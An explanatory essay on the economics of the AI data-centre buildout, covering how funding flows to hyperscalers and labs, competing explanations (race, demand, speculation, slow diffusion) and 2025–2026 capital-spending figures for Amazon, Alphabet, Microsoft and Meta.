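# Economic and social pressure for faster AI deployment, and what the AI buildout is for

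## What is being built and what the question asks

The AI buildout is the construction of data centres for artificial intelligence and of the chips, networks and power supply they need. It began growing rapidly after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. The research group Epoch AI reported in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that AI-related sales at Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, more than quadrupled in 2023. It expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026.

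Data centres supply computing power, or compute. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Users* (2026) calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of one Nvidia H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times that of an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The industry also measures compute by electrical capacity, and a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs roughly $50 billion to build, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*.

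AI developers use compute mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model or improves it. The model processes data, software measures its errors and adjusts the model's numerical settings, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. Inference runs a finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Research compute is a wider category than training because it includes experiments and other development work that never results in a released model. Deployment means putting AI systems to use, which includes developers releasing them and organisations and people adopting them.

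### From investor to user

Investors typically fund the buildout through hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta. These companies have large older businesses in software, advertising and retail, and for years the profits covered what they built. Free cash flow, the cash from operations that remains after a company has paid for new assets, shows whether they still do. Martin (2026), in *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*, reported that Microsoft still had $18.6 billion in free cash flow in the quarter that ended in September 2026. Alphabet's was negative by $9.1 billion, and Meta's had also turned negative. A company with negative free cash flow has to run down its savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same rate.

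The hyperscaler records the dollar as capital expenditure, money spent on assets that last for years. Of the $41 billion Microsoft (2026) reported for the quarter to June, roughly two thirds went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, and the rest on long-lived ones such as data-centre sites. The company depreciates its servers over six years. The sites should last 15 years or more, according to an earlier earnings call reported by the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2025). About 67 cents of the dollar therefore go to companies such as Nvidia and AMD, which design processors and pay others to make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more than 90% of all AI chips, according to *Follow the Money* by the investment firm Catalyst. The remaining 33 cents go to landlords, builders and the makers of cooling and electrical equipment.

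Once the data centre is running, the hyperscaler can rent it out. Frontier labs, which develop the most capable AI models, are among the largest tenants. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, while Google DeepMind uses its parent company's. Labs pay their rent partly from sales and partly with money from their investors. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, attributed the need for investment to the large upfront costs of training models and running them for users, in an interview quoted by R&D World. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still held most of it, according to figures from its share-sale prospectus cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi.

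Labs also commit to paying for computing capacity long before they receive it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists a commitment to Amazon of at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Such a contract gives the hyperscaler a reason to build and a commitment it can show its lenders.

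The last person in the chain is the user, who pays the lab a monthly subscription or a price per token, the small unit of text or code that a model reads and writes. The lab passes some of that money to the hyperscaler as rent. But the chain also has loops. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) describes how Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its model Claude and compete with it. A dollar can leave Amazon as an investment in Anthropic and come back as rent without any user having paid. This is called circular financing, in which a supplier invests in its own customer.

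Much of the money never passes through a frontier lab. Microsoft earned nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 from other customers, many of whom were buying ordinary storage and software. Epoch AI estimated that the five labs with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It said the rest probably went to smaller developers, freely downloadable models, and systems that generate images or choose what appears in a social-media feed.

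### Switching compute between research and customers

Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the same chip can do either job. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic was running Claude on a million of Amazon's own chips at Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centres spread over three American states. Most of the chips handled inference, but in the evening, when customers needed less, Anthropic switched some of them to training runs, which it paused during the day. Counting a site's buildings, chips and power lines therefore doesn't show how much of its capacity is being used for training or inference at a given time.

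A whole data centre can change its purpose too. The AI company xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis for its own model, Grok. In May 2026 SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, leased all of it to Anthropic, which wanted the capacity mainly to raise the usage limits on Claude. In its share prospectus, SpaceX told investors that it could use its compute for its own AI or sell access to others, and that either side could end the agreement with Anthropic on 90 days' notice (cited in Willison, 2026).

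Microsoft has made this flexibility a policy. According to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, chief executive Satya Nadella calls data-centre assets "fungible" when they can serve the company's own products, other firms' products or research. In January 2026 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that new chips go first to the company's own applications and then to research and development, with the remainder going to Azure, the business that rents computing power to customers. Azure had grown by 39% in the latest quarter, and Hood said that growth would have exceeded 40% if Azure had received all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters. Sales figures therefore partly reflect how the company allocates chips, and are a poor guide to customer demand.

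Not all AI equipment can switch easily between training and inference. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Colossus 1's mix of chip types made it poorly suited to training a large model. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), wrote that training a frontier model and running a fast, interactive agent place different demands on equipment. OpenAI has designed a chip, Jalapeño, for inference. We can infer something about purpose from an order for chips of that sort, but very little from an order for general-purpose AI chips.

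Company accounts fill only part of the gap. Microsoft and Google do not report their AI business separately, as The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI success is more about getting intense* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic described its compute in its prospectus as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and did not disclose how it allocates it, although Tom's Hardware estimated from the accounts that serving customers took at most 27% of the compute bill in the first half of 2026. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI often has to estimate their compute from electrical capacity or spending, with wide margins of error. Knowing who owns the compute does not show who uses it either, because about half of Google's compute for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and runs Google's own models for companies.

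### Three claims

People often describe the buildout as a rush to spend money on AI to get more AI, faster. That description combines three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

- The spending claim: most of the money goes to compute, data centres and deployment.
- The purpose claim: the companies spend it in order to have more AI and to have it sooner.
- The feedback claim: each round of spending makes the next round larger and faster.

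The spending claim can largely be tested against accounts and contracts. It is stronger if chips, buildings, power and rented capacity outweigh wages, marketing and everything else that AI companies pay for, and weaker if a large part of what companies label as AI investment serves older businesses. At Meta, for example, outside estimates cited by Epoch AI suggest that AI chips were split about equally in mid-2025 between frontier AI and the systems that select posts and advertisements. The result also depends on whose spending is counted, since a lab and a hyperscaler spend money on quite different things.

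The purpose claim is harder to test, because proof that the buildout accelerates AI would not prove that anyone built it for that reason. A property company might build a data centre only to collect rent, but it would still speed up AI if its tenant trained models there. Companies' statements of intent help a little. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026), the company's finance chief denied that building the most infrastructure was the objective and wrote that OpenAI adds capacity "against credible demand". By contrast, Anthropic told investors that the compute it devotes to its own use of Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development", in a passage that Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* quotes. According to thezvi, the core of Anthropic's business plan is AI that improves AI.

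Both companies were addressing people whose money they wanted, so their actions when their aims conflict are better evidence than their statements. When Microsoft gives scarce chips to its researchers while paying customers wait, it gives up revenue now for better products later, which supports the purpose claim. It would count against the claim if a company built capacity only after customers had signed contracts, and made its researchers wait whenever those customers wanted more.

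"Further deployment" can mean serving more users now with existing models, or building the next models sooner so that there is something more capable to deploy. Anthropic leased Colossus 1 to serve more users, and it uses Claude internally to write code and run experiments for the next models. In the short term the two goals compete, because a chip serving customers can't be used for training at the same time. Over several years they may support each other, since customers' payments can fund research and better models can attract customers. Crowded services and rising use are evidence about the first meaning only. Evidence about the second would be how much compute goes to research and whether new models arrive sooner.

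### Growth and self-reinforcement

Companies themselves have made the feedback claim. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, describes a cycle that "compounds", in which compute makes better research possible, better models bring wider adoption, adoption brings revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. Another OpenAI page adds that as models improve and each token becomes cheaper to produce, customers take on more complex work, which needs more compute.

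Friar supported the argument with OpenAI's own growth. Its capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. Growth this fast does not by itself make a process self-reinforcing.

Two hypothetical firms each start with one data centre and double their number every year, to two, four, eight and sixteen. An investor has promised the first firm the money for one new centre, then two, four and eight, whatever happens. The second has no investor, but each of its centres earns enough in a year to build another. Their growth looks identical on a chart. If each firm loses one centre to a fire when it has four, the first still builds its next four and eight on schedule, reaching seven and then fifteen, so it stays one centre behind. The second can build only three more, so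 it reaches six and then twelve, which puts it two behind and then four. The number of centres the second firm can build each year depends on how many it already has, while the first firm's does not.

The strength of such feedback matters as much as its existence. Let r be the number of dollars of further building that one extra dollar brings about before the equipment it bought wears out. If r is zero, there is no feedback. If r is between zero and one, the extra dollar leads to total spending of 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) dollars as the effect dies away. With r at 0.5, for example, the total is two dollars. If r is one or more, each round of extra spending is at least as large as the one before, until something outside the process stops it, such as a shortage of power. The feedback claim is true in a weak sense whenever r is above zero, but r must be much higher for a buildout to keep growing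 without fresh support from outside.

OpenAI's figures are not enough to determine r. Compute and revenue would rise together if compute produced the revenue, but also if outside investors paid for the compute and customers arrived for other reasons. Friar notes that companies must commit to compute years in advance, so OpenAI had to arrange much of its 2025 capacity before it had earned its 2025 revenue. Other people paid for much of that capacity because they believed in future sales. This can still be feedback if earlier results created that belief. One round can enlarge the next by supplying money for it or by giving someone else a stronger reason to provide the money.

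The most useful evidence comes from surprises. The claim that feedback drives the growth of the AI buildout gains support if a lab sells more than it expected and then orders more compute than it had planned, or if a company loses sales because its data centre is late and then cuts its next project. It also gains support if better models measurably shorten the time needed to build their successors. If spending plans stay the same when revenue disappoints, or if the money comes from a government or an investor who would have paid regardless, the growth has some other cause.

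## Four explanations of the buildout

People explain the AI buildout in four main ways. Some see a race that no company or country can safely leave. The executives who approve the spending usually say customers want more computing power than they can get. Critics see a speculative boom, in which investors have paid for capacity that now needs users. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, whose use will spread slowly however much companies build.

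### A race

In a race, each company goes faster than it would otherwise choose because its rivals are going fast. Many of the people who describe AI development as a race work for the companies involved and would like to slow down. One of them is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) warned of a "race to the bottom" spurred by commercial incentives. He considers it reckless to build AI too fast, but thinks that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. Anthropic had hoped to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, so that others would compete on safety too. By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that this wasn't enough and that developers also had to improve their models more slowly.

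OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that month that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him and reported that executives and researchers were asking governments and rivals to restrain the whole field because they didn't believe they could safely slow down alone. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone held back.

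The argument depends on how much a competitor loses by coming second. Quartz summarised an earlier essay by Amodei as saying that the prize is so large that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. Governments can reason in the same way. President Trump opposed slowing American development on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Amodei accepts that democratic countries can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

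If a race explains the buildout, we should expect labs to reserve a large share of their compute for research and training even while paying customers wait. They should also pay extra for chips that arrive early, and keep prices low when they would otherwise lose users to a rival. When one lab releases a new model, others should release theirs sooner, and a believable agreement to slow down should lengthen the gaps between releases. Adoption matters less here than in the other explanations, because a lab that fears being overtaken will keep building through a disappointing year of sales as long as it can still borrow the money.

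### Unmet demand

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told shareholders in a 2026 letter that AI was not a bubble and that the roughly $200 billion Amazon was spending that year was not "on a hunch" (summarised in Amazon, 2026). He wrote that customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the capacity. OpenAI alone had committed more than $100 billion. Amazon's cloud business was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it, and still had to turn customers away.

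Jassy made the same case all year. In July he raised the forecast to $220 billion, mainly because memory had become more expensive, and said Amazon would still be short of capacity in 2026 and probably in 2027 (Fortune, 2026). By October he was saying that Amazon had sold most of its capacity for 2027 and "a good chunk" of 2028's. According to CNA's *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* (2026), he thought Amazon could invest a lot more without wasting the money.

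He responds to worries about Amazon's cash by saying that a fast-growing cloud business has to pay for capacity before it can collect revenue from it. Amazon buys land, chips and power equipment six to 24 months before it can bill customers for them. Suppose every $100 of capacity brings in $30 a year, after running costs, for the six years after it is bought. A company that spends $100, then $200, then $400 in successive years will be short of cash by $100, $170 and $310 in those years. Every project is profitable, since each $100 spent eventually brings in $180, but the annual shortfall keeps growing until the company stops doubling its spending.

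Jassy's reasoning is sound, but a buildout that loses money could have similar early cash flows. If each $100 of capacity brought in only $15 a year, the company would get back $90 in total and lose money on everything it built. Its cash shortfalls in the first three years would be $100, $185 and $355, much like those of the successful company. Negative free cash flow early in a buildout is therefore weak evidence of whether the buildout will be profitable.

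Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, made the demand case in July 2026, when she told analysts that the company would keep investing as long as it saw an attractive return. She said Alphabet had increased its capacity considerably over three years, but demand from cloud customers and its own businesses was still growing faster (transcript in Statementdog, *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). She also raised the year's spending forecast by $15 billion, mainly because Alphabet could get capacity delivered sooner.

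The economist Jessica Wachter supports this view from outside the industry. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, asked what the companies must believe for their spending to make sense. In their model, the AI sector produces output Y from its capital K and its productivity z:

Y = z^(1−α) K^α

Here α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. A company keeps adding capital until one more dollar of it earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return investors require. That happens at a fixed ratio of K to z, so if productivity doubles, the amount of capital worth owning doubles too. Wachter and Wachter reasoned in the other direction, using the investment they projected through 2027 to infer that productivity in the AI sector must have jumped by a factor of about 2.7 and that companies were adding capital to catch up.

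The 2.7 figure measures what managers believe, so an executive who had badly overestimated demand would produce the same investment data as one who had judged it correctly. Wachter accepts that companies may be overinvesting, as they did in fibre-optic cable in the 1990s, and says that their earnings will have to rise roughly in line with the productivity jump. But in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), she warns that "there's also such a thing as investing too little". She considers the risk of overinvestment ordinary for the stock market, since people are already paying OpenAI and Anthropic, which in turn pay the hyperscalers.

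If unmet demand explains the buildout, most new compute should go to customers and be fully used soon after it comes online. Rents for chips, including older ones, should stay high while the shortage lasts, and users should keep buying when a lab raises its prices. Labs would release a model when they had enough capacity to serve it, so a shortage of chips would delay some releases. Organisations would adopt AI because it was worth the price to them, and would not need discounts or mandates.

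### A speculative boom

Demand depends on price, and almost any product will sell out if investors cover enough of its cost. The technology writer Ed Zitron thinks this is roughly the state of AI. *Concentration Risk* (Zitron, 2026) argues that the industry's "underlying financials and demand do not make sense" and that a financial crisis is developing in Silicon Valley. The title refers to the danger of relying on a handful of customers or investments. In Amazon's letter, a $100 billion commitment from OpenAI looks like strong demand, but someone who shares Zitron's worry would see a very large bet on one customer that still needs its own investors.

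Zitron also sees the labs' announcements as salesmanship. In September 2026 several executives declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, had arrived or nearly arrived. Nvidia's chief executive did so in reply to a post that called Abilene, Texas, the birthplace of AGI. Zitron's sources told him that at most four of the eight buildings at OpenAI's Abilene data centre were working. He linked the announcements to OpenAI and Anthropic's rush to sell shares to the public.

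Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, made the narrower claim in November 2026 that the race in capital expenditure might peak that year, or at least pause. In a research note, the bank cited the credit markets, where lenders were demanding higher interest from companies and the price of insurance against default had risen. According to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the note, lenders had become less willing to finance AI projects while the technology companies were still expanding them. Wood's argument doesn't depend on customers disliking AI, because a buildout that relies on borrowed money can stop when lenders become nervous.

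The Irish Times (2026) distinguished a bubble, in which prices rise above any rational estimate of future returns, from a boom that may turn into a bust. In a boom, investors can make a sensible bet on an uncertain technology and still lose their money.

The financial historian John Turner uses the term "useful bubble" for a period of overspending that hurts investors but benefits society (reported in Mint, 2026). His examples are the railway investments of the 19th century and the dot-com boom, both of which produced valuable infrastructure quickly. According to Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*, the companies that laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, so later internet businesses could use it at almost no cost.

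AI chips may not leave the lasting benefit that railways did. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, noted that chips account for about 60% of the cost of AI infrastructure and last only a few years. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* pointed out that much of the expense of fibre-optic networks lay in digging and laying ducts, which last for decades and make it cheap to replace the cable inside them. The nearest equivalents in AI are the buildings and power connections, which outlast the chips by many years. A crash in AI could therefore leave behind useful sites and a few years of cheap computing, but most of the money would have gone on equipment that soon needed replacing.

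*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* presents a stronger version of the idea that a bubble can be useful. In its model, AI investment shifts income towards the owners of capital, who save more as they become richer, and their savings can support still more capital. The economy can settle at a low or a high level of capital. Investors who price assets rationally keep it at the low level because they have no reason to fund the transition. Overly optimistic investors overvalue assets and can fund it. If their optimism is strong enough and lasts long enough, the high level then sustains itself, but if the optimism fades too early, the economy falls back.

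If speculation explains the buildout, we would expect companies to build data centres before there is enough paying demand, leaving some compute idle or used by people who pay little or nothing for it. Prices for AI services would start below cost and rise when investors wanted their money back. Chip rental prices would fall as new data centres opened. Labs would time their announcements to help them raise money. Adoption would depend on heavy promotion, with companies adding AI to products whose users hadn't asked for it. Many customers would leave when the discounts ended.

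### Normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is about what happens after a powerful technology is invented, and wasn't written to explain the buildout. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that people should think of AI as a tool that societies take up and adapt, not as a separate species or a potential superintelligence. They present this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

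The prediction depends on separating several stages that people often treat as one. In slides with the same title, Narayanan's example of invention is language models, and his example of innovation, which turns an invention into a product, is a code editor with built-in AI. In the diffusion that follows, early adopters use the editor to write simple apps, and later people change their habits to suit the technology, perhaps by having software made for their own needs. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. A hospital adopting it still has to test it, train its staff, change its procedures and satisfy its regulator. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to trail decades behind what the technology can do.

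Jassy also compares AI to electricity but draws the opposite lesson. He wrote that electricity took 40 years to transform industry and that AI appears to be moving ten times faster. As evidence, he cited how quickly ChatGPT gained users and the revenue of the leading labs. Narayanan and Kapoor see those as signs of early adoption, since a person can open a chatbot in a minute while their employer takes years to reorganise.

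After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some disappointed users decided that AI must be a normal technology after all. That September, Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these new supporters had probably misunderstood the thesis, and that one product should not change anyone's view of where AI was heading. By the same reasoning, an impressive model doesn't refute a claim about diffusion unless it also shortens the later stages. In February 2026 the two co-wrote a paper with others that proposed measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability was lagging behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). An agent that books 95 trips out of 100 correctly is accurate, but if nobody can predict which five it will get wrong, someone has to check all 100.

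Critics answer that AI may not stay a tool. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and that it underrates the changes superintelligent AI could bring. The disagreement is largely about whether AI can itself do the work of adaptation. If it could rewrite a company's software, retrain its staff and test its own reliability, the later stages would speed up along with the first, though the hospital's regulator might still be slow.

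If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, paid use should be concentrated for years in a few fields, such as programming, where mistakes are easy to find and fix. Lower prices would bring in less new business than sellers hope for, because tokens are a small part of what an organisation spends to change how it works. More frequent releases would also make little difference and might cause some buyers to wait. New data centres could make AI faster and cheaper for existing users but would do little to shorten the time between first trial and routine use.

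### Which explanations can be true together

The same transaction can fit several of these explanations. When OpenAI orders capacity from Amazon, Amazon sees customer demand, OpenAI may be trying to keep up with Anthropic and Google, and the people who finance OpenAI may be speculating. A race among labs produces real orders for hyperscalers, so full order books don't show that end users want that much AI.

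A company can also have more than one motive. On the call in which Ashkenazi described demand exceeding supply, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the first priority for the company's own AI chips was to compete at the frontier of developing artificial general intelligence. Jassy's letter emphasizes customers, but he also calls AI a "land rush" and says that Amazon is investing to be the leader. Investors press companies both to spend and to hold back. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reported that they feared both overspending and falling behind rivals by spending too little.

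Slow diffusion is compatible with any of these motives, because it concerns what happens after the buildout. It also makes a bust more likely. If AI takes 20 years to transform the economy and chips last six, today's investors could be right about the technology and still lose most of their money. Compute could still run short in the meantime, because a small number of programmers running agents all day can use more of it than millions of people asking occasional questions.

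Other combinations are harder to defend. Investors can't fail to recover the cost of capacity that customers are paying for in full, although one data centre may be profitable while another fails. If a lead of a few months in AI would decide which country dominates the century, AI isn't a "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Governments might still race if AI is normal, because they only have to believe that a short lead would be decisive.

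The explanations also differ on how one round of spending might lead to a larger one. In a race, a company's spending gives its rivals a reason to spend. With unmet demand, customers' payments fund more building. In a speculative boom, rising share prices and easy credit fund it, but both can reverse quickly. If use spreads slowly, revenue comes too late to pay for the next round, so the money has to come from elsewhere.

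### Where the explanations part

All four explanations allow for a great deal of spending, so the total does little to distinguish them. It is more useful to know what the money buys, and whether budgets are rising because companies want more capacity or because the same capacity costs more. Public spending can show whether states are racing each other. A government that feared a rival would pay for AI even without a commercial return and try to hold the rival back, while one that mainly wanted a return would behave like any other investor.

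The race and unmet-demand explanations differ most clearly on whether researchers or paying customers get scarce chips first. Financial evidence distinguishes demand from speculation. If demand is driving the buildout, customers other than the labs and their investors should pay enough to cover the cost of what they use, and building should slow when orders fall rather than when credit tightens.

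AI companies are in a race if they release models sooner, or test them less, than they would if they could be sure that others would wait. Rivalry alone doesn't prove this, because firms in most industries watch their competitors. If AI speeds up its own development, a small lead could grow, which would raise the stakes, strengthen the case for racing and weaken the comparison with electricity.

The explanations also differ on adoption. Rapid, voluntary use that continues after prices rise would support Jassy, while use that depends on discounts and pressure from managers would support Zitron. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect wide experimentation but much slower change in how organisations work. Finally, the explanations differ on what holds AI back. Jassy and Ashkenazi point to a shortage of capacity, which more chips and power would relieve. If the main obstacles are instead procedures,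 regulation and trust, a company could double its data centres without making its customers any readier to use them.

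## How much companies are spending, and on what

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was also 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. They probably spent a little over $400 billion in 2025, judging by the roughly $114 billion they spent in that year's third quarter. In October 2026 the companies expected to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the full year, nearly three times as much as in 2024.

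Amazon spends the most. Its capital spending was $128 billion in 2025, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). Amazon said this was $50.7 billion more than in 2024, so it must have spent about $77 billion that year. Alphabet's spending has grown faster. In October 2025, Alphabet expected to spend $91 billion to $93 billion that year, according to Expansión's *Alphabet supera los 100,000 mdd en un solo trimestre por primera vez* (2025), and its forecast for 2026 is more than twice that.

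| Company | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Share of revenue, third quarter 2026 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $36 billion | $78.7 billion | 39% | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $24 billion | $51.4 billion | 40% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $35 billion | $45.2 billion | 49% | $170 billion |
| Meta | $19 billion | $34.9 billion | 54% | $135–145 billion |
| Together | $114 billion | $210 billion | 43% | $720–740 billion |

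These are very large shares of revenue. Meta took in $64.6 billion during the quarter, according to TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* (2026), and spent more than half of it on capital assets.

The forecasts have mostly risen during the year. In January the four companies expected to spend about $640 billion in 2026, and by July the range was $720 billion to $745 billion. The top of the range fell slightly in October because Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reported that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies and said demand still exceeded supply. Some of the remaining forecasts depend on heavy spending in the fourth quarter. Alphabet would have to spend at least $63 billion that quarter to reach the bottom of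 its range, and Meta at least $49 billion, about 40% more than it spent in the third quarter.

None of the four had given a figure for 2027 by the end of October. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts that its spending would increase significantly (quoted in TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, 2026). Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined trillion dollars unless the industry deliberately slows down.

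The research firm TrendForce counts nine companies, adding Oracle and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to the American four. It expects the nine to spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The two forecasts for 2027 are hard to reconcile. The five added companies account for roughly $230 billion of the 2026 total, and if the American four spend only $1 trillion in 2027, those five would have to more than double their spending for the total to reach $1.5 trillion.

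### Why the totals differ

Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter was $45.2 billion, about 30% more than a year earlier, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт*. That total includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Without them, Microsoft spent $39.4 billion on equipment and buildings it bought outright, an increase of 103%, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). The growth rates differ because leases made up a much smaller part of the total than they had a year before.

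Meta counts leases differently from Microsoft. For finance leases, its $34.9 billion includes only the principal it repaid during the quarter. If each company leased an identical data centre worth $1 billion for 20 years, Microsoft would add $1 billion to its capital spending when the lease began, while Meta would add an average of $50 million a year. Totals that combine the two companies' figures therefore mix the two methods.

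Some data centres barely appear in the tenant's figures during construction. Meta owns 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and its partners are responsible for the rest. It will start paying to lease the sites in 2028 and 2029. Google now sells its own AI chips, called TPUs, to other companies. Chips it holds for sale count as inventory, so they are missing from its capital spending even though they will end up in a data centre.

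Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June, which causes more confusion. In April 2026 Hood said the company expected to invest $190 billion "this year", and in October she put investment for the 2026 calendar year at about $170 billion. Fitzgerald records only one cut to the calendar-year forecast, of $5 billion in October. The difference between Hood's two figures looks like a $20 billion cut only if both are assumed to cover the same twelve months.

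A lot of Amazon's total has little to do with AI, because the company also buys warehouses, robots and satellites. Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, or 65%, compared with an average of 44% over ten years. Without Amazon's other spending, the four companies' total falls from $210 billion to about $183 billion. That is still more than they spent on AI, because AWS, Azure and Google Cloud also need ordinary servers and storage.

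AI accounts for a larger share of the growth in spending than of total spending. Amazon (2026) said that it spent $94.8 billion more on property and equipment in the twelve months to September 2026 than in the previous twelve months, and that the increase was primarily for AI. For the twelve months to June 2026, the year-over-year increase was $66.1 billion.

### Servers, buildings and power

Alphabet gives the clearest account of what it buys. It spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, the vast majority of it on what it calls technical infrastructure. About 65% of that infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35% on data centres, which last between seven and 40. If all $51.4 billion had gone on technical infrastructure, that would be about $33 billion for servers and networking equipment and $18 billion for data centres.

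Servers have shorter lives than data centres, so they are an even larger part of the long-run cost. Spread over six years, $33 billion of servers costs Alphabet about $5.6 billion a year. If the data centres last 20 years on average, $18 billion of them costs $0.9 billion a year. Servers and networks are 65% of the purchase price but would then be about 86% of the annual cost. Alphabet will also have to replace the servers in the early 2030s to keep the capacity it has.

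The 35% covers a data centre's power and cooling equipment as well as the building itself. It doesn't include electricity, which is a running cost. A shortage of power can therefore hold up a project even though power equipment is a fairly small part of the budget.

A growing share of the money is going to servers. In July, Alphabet planned to spend around 60% of its total for the year on them (S&P Global, 2026). *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent about 75% of its third-quarter total on short-lived assets, mainly processors, up from two thirds in the previous three quarters. ServerNews interprets this as a decision to favour equipment that pays for itself quickly.

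Two less deliberate causes could produce the same shift. Memory has become more expensive, which raises the cost of a server but not of the building that houses it. Other companies also delivered some of Microsoft's capacity late, and much of that was probably in leased data centres, which count as long-lived assets. Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets rose from about $27 billion in the June quarter to $34 billion in the September quarter, while its spending on long-lived ones fell from roughly $14 billion to $11 billion. Some of that fall should reverse when the delayed capacity is delivered.

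### Higher prices

When Microsoft announced its $190 billion plan in April 2026, it attributed about $25 billion of it, or 13%, to higher component prices, according to Gerut (2026), in *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending*. The proportion was similar for a single quarter, in which Microsoft expected to spend just over $40 billion, including $5 billion because of higher prices. Meta also cited component costs when it raised its forecast that month. Amazon's $20 billion increase in July, which Jassy blamed mainly on memory, was about 9% of its new total.

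If higher prices take up 13% of a budget, they account for a larger share of its growth. The four companies spent about $96 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If all of them faced the same price increases as Microsoft, higher prices accounted for about $27 billion of that, or between a quarter and a third. By the same method, higher prices accounted for more than half of Microsoft's own increase, which was only about $10 billion including leases. These are rough estimates, since companies buy different equipment and some have long-term contracts that protect them from price rises. They suggest that most of the four companies' combined increase paid for additional equipment.

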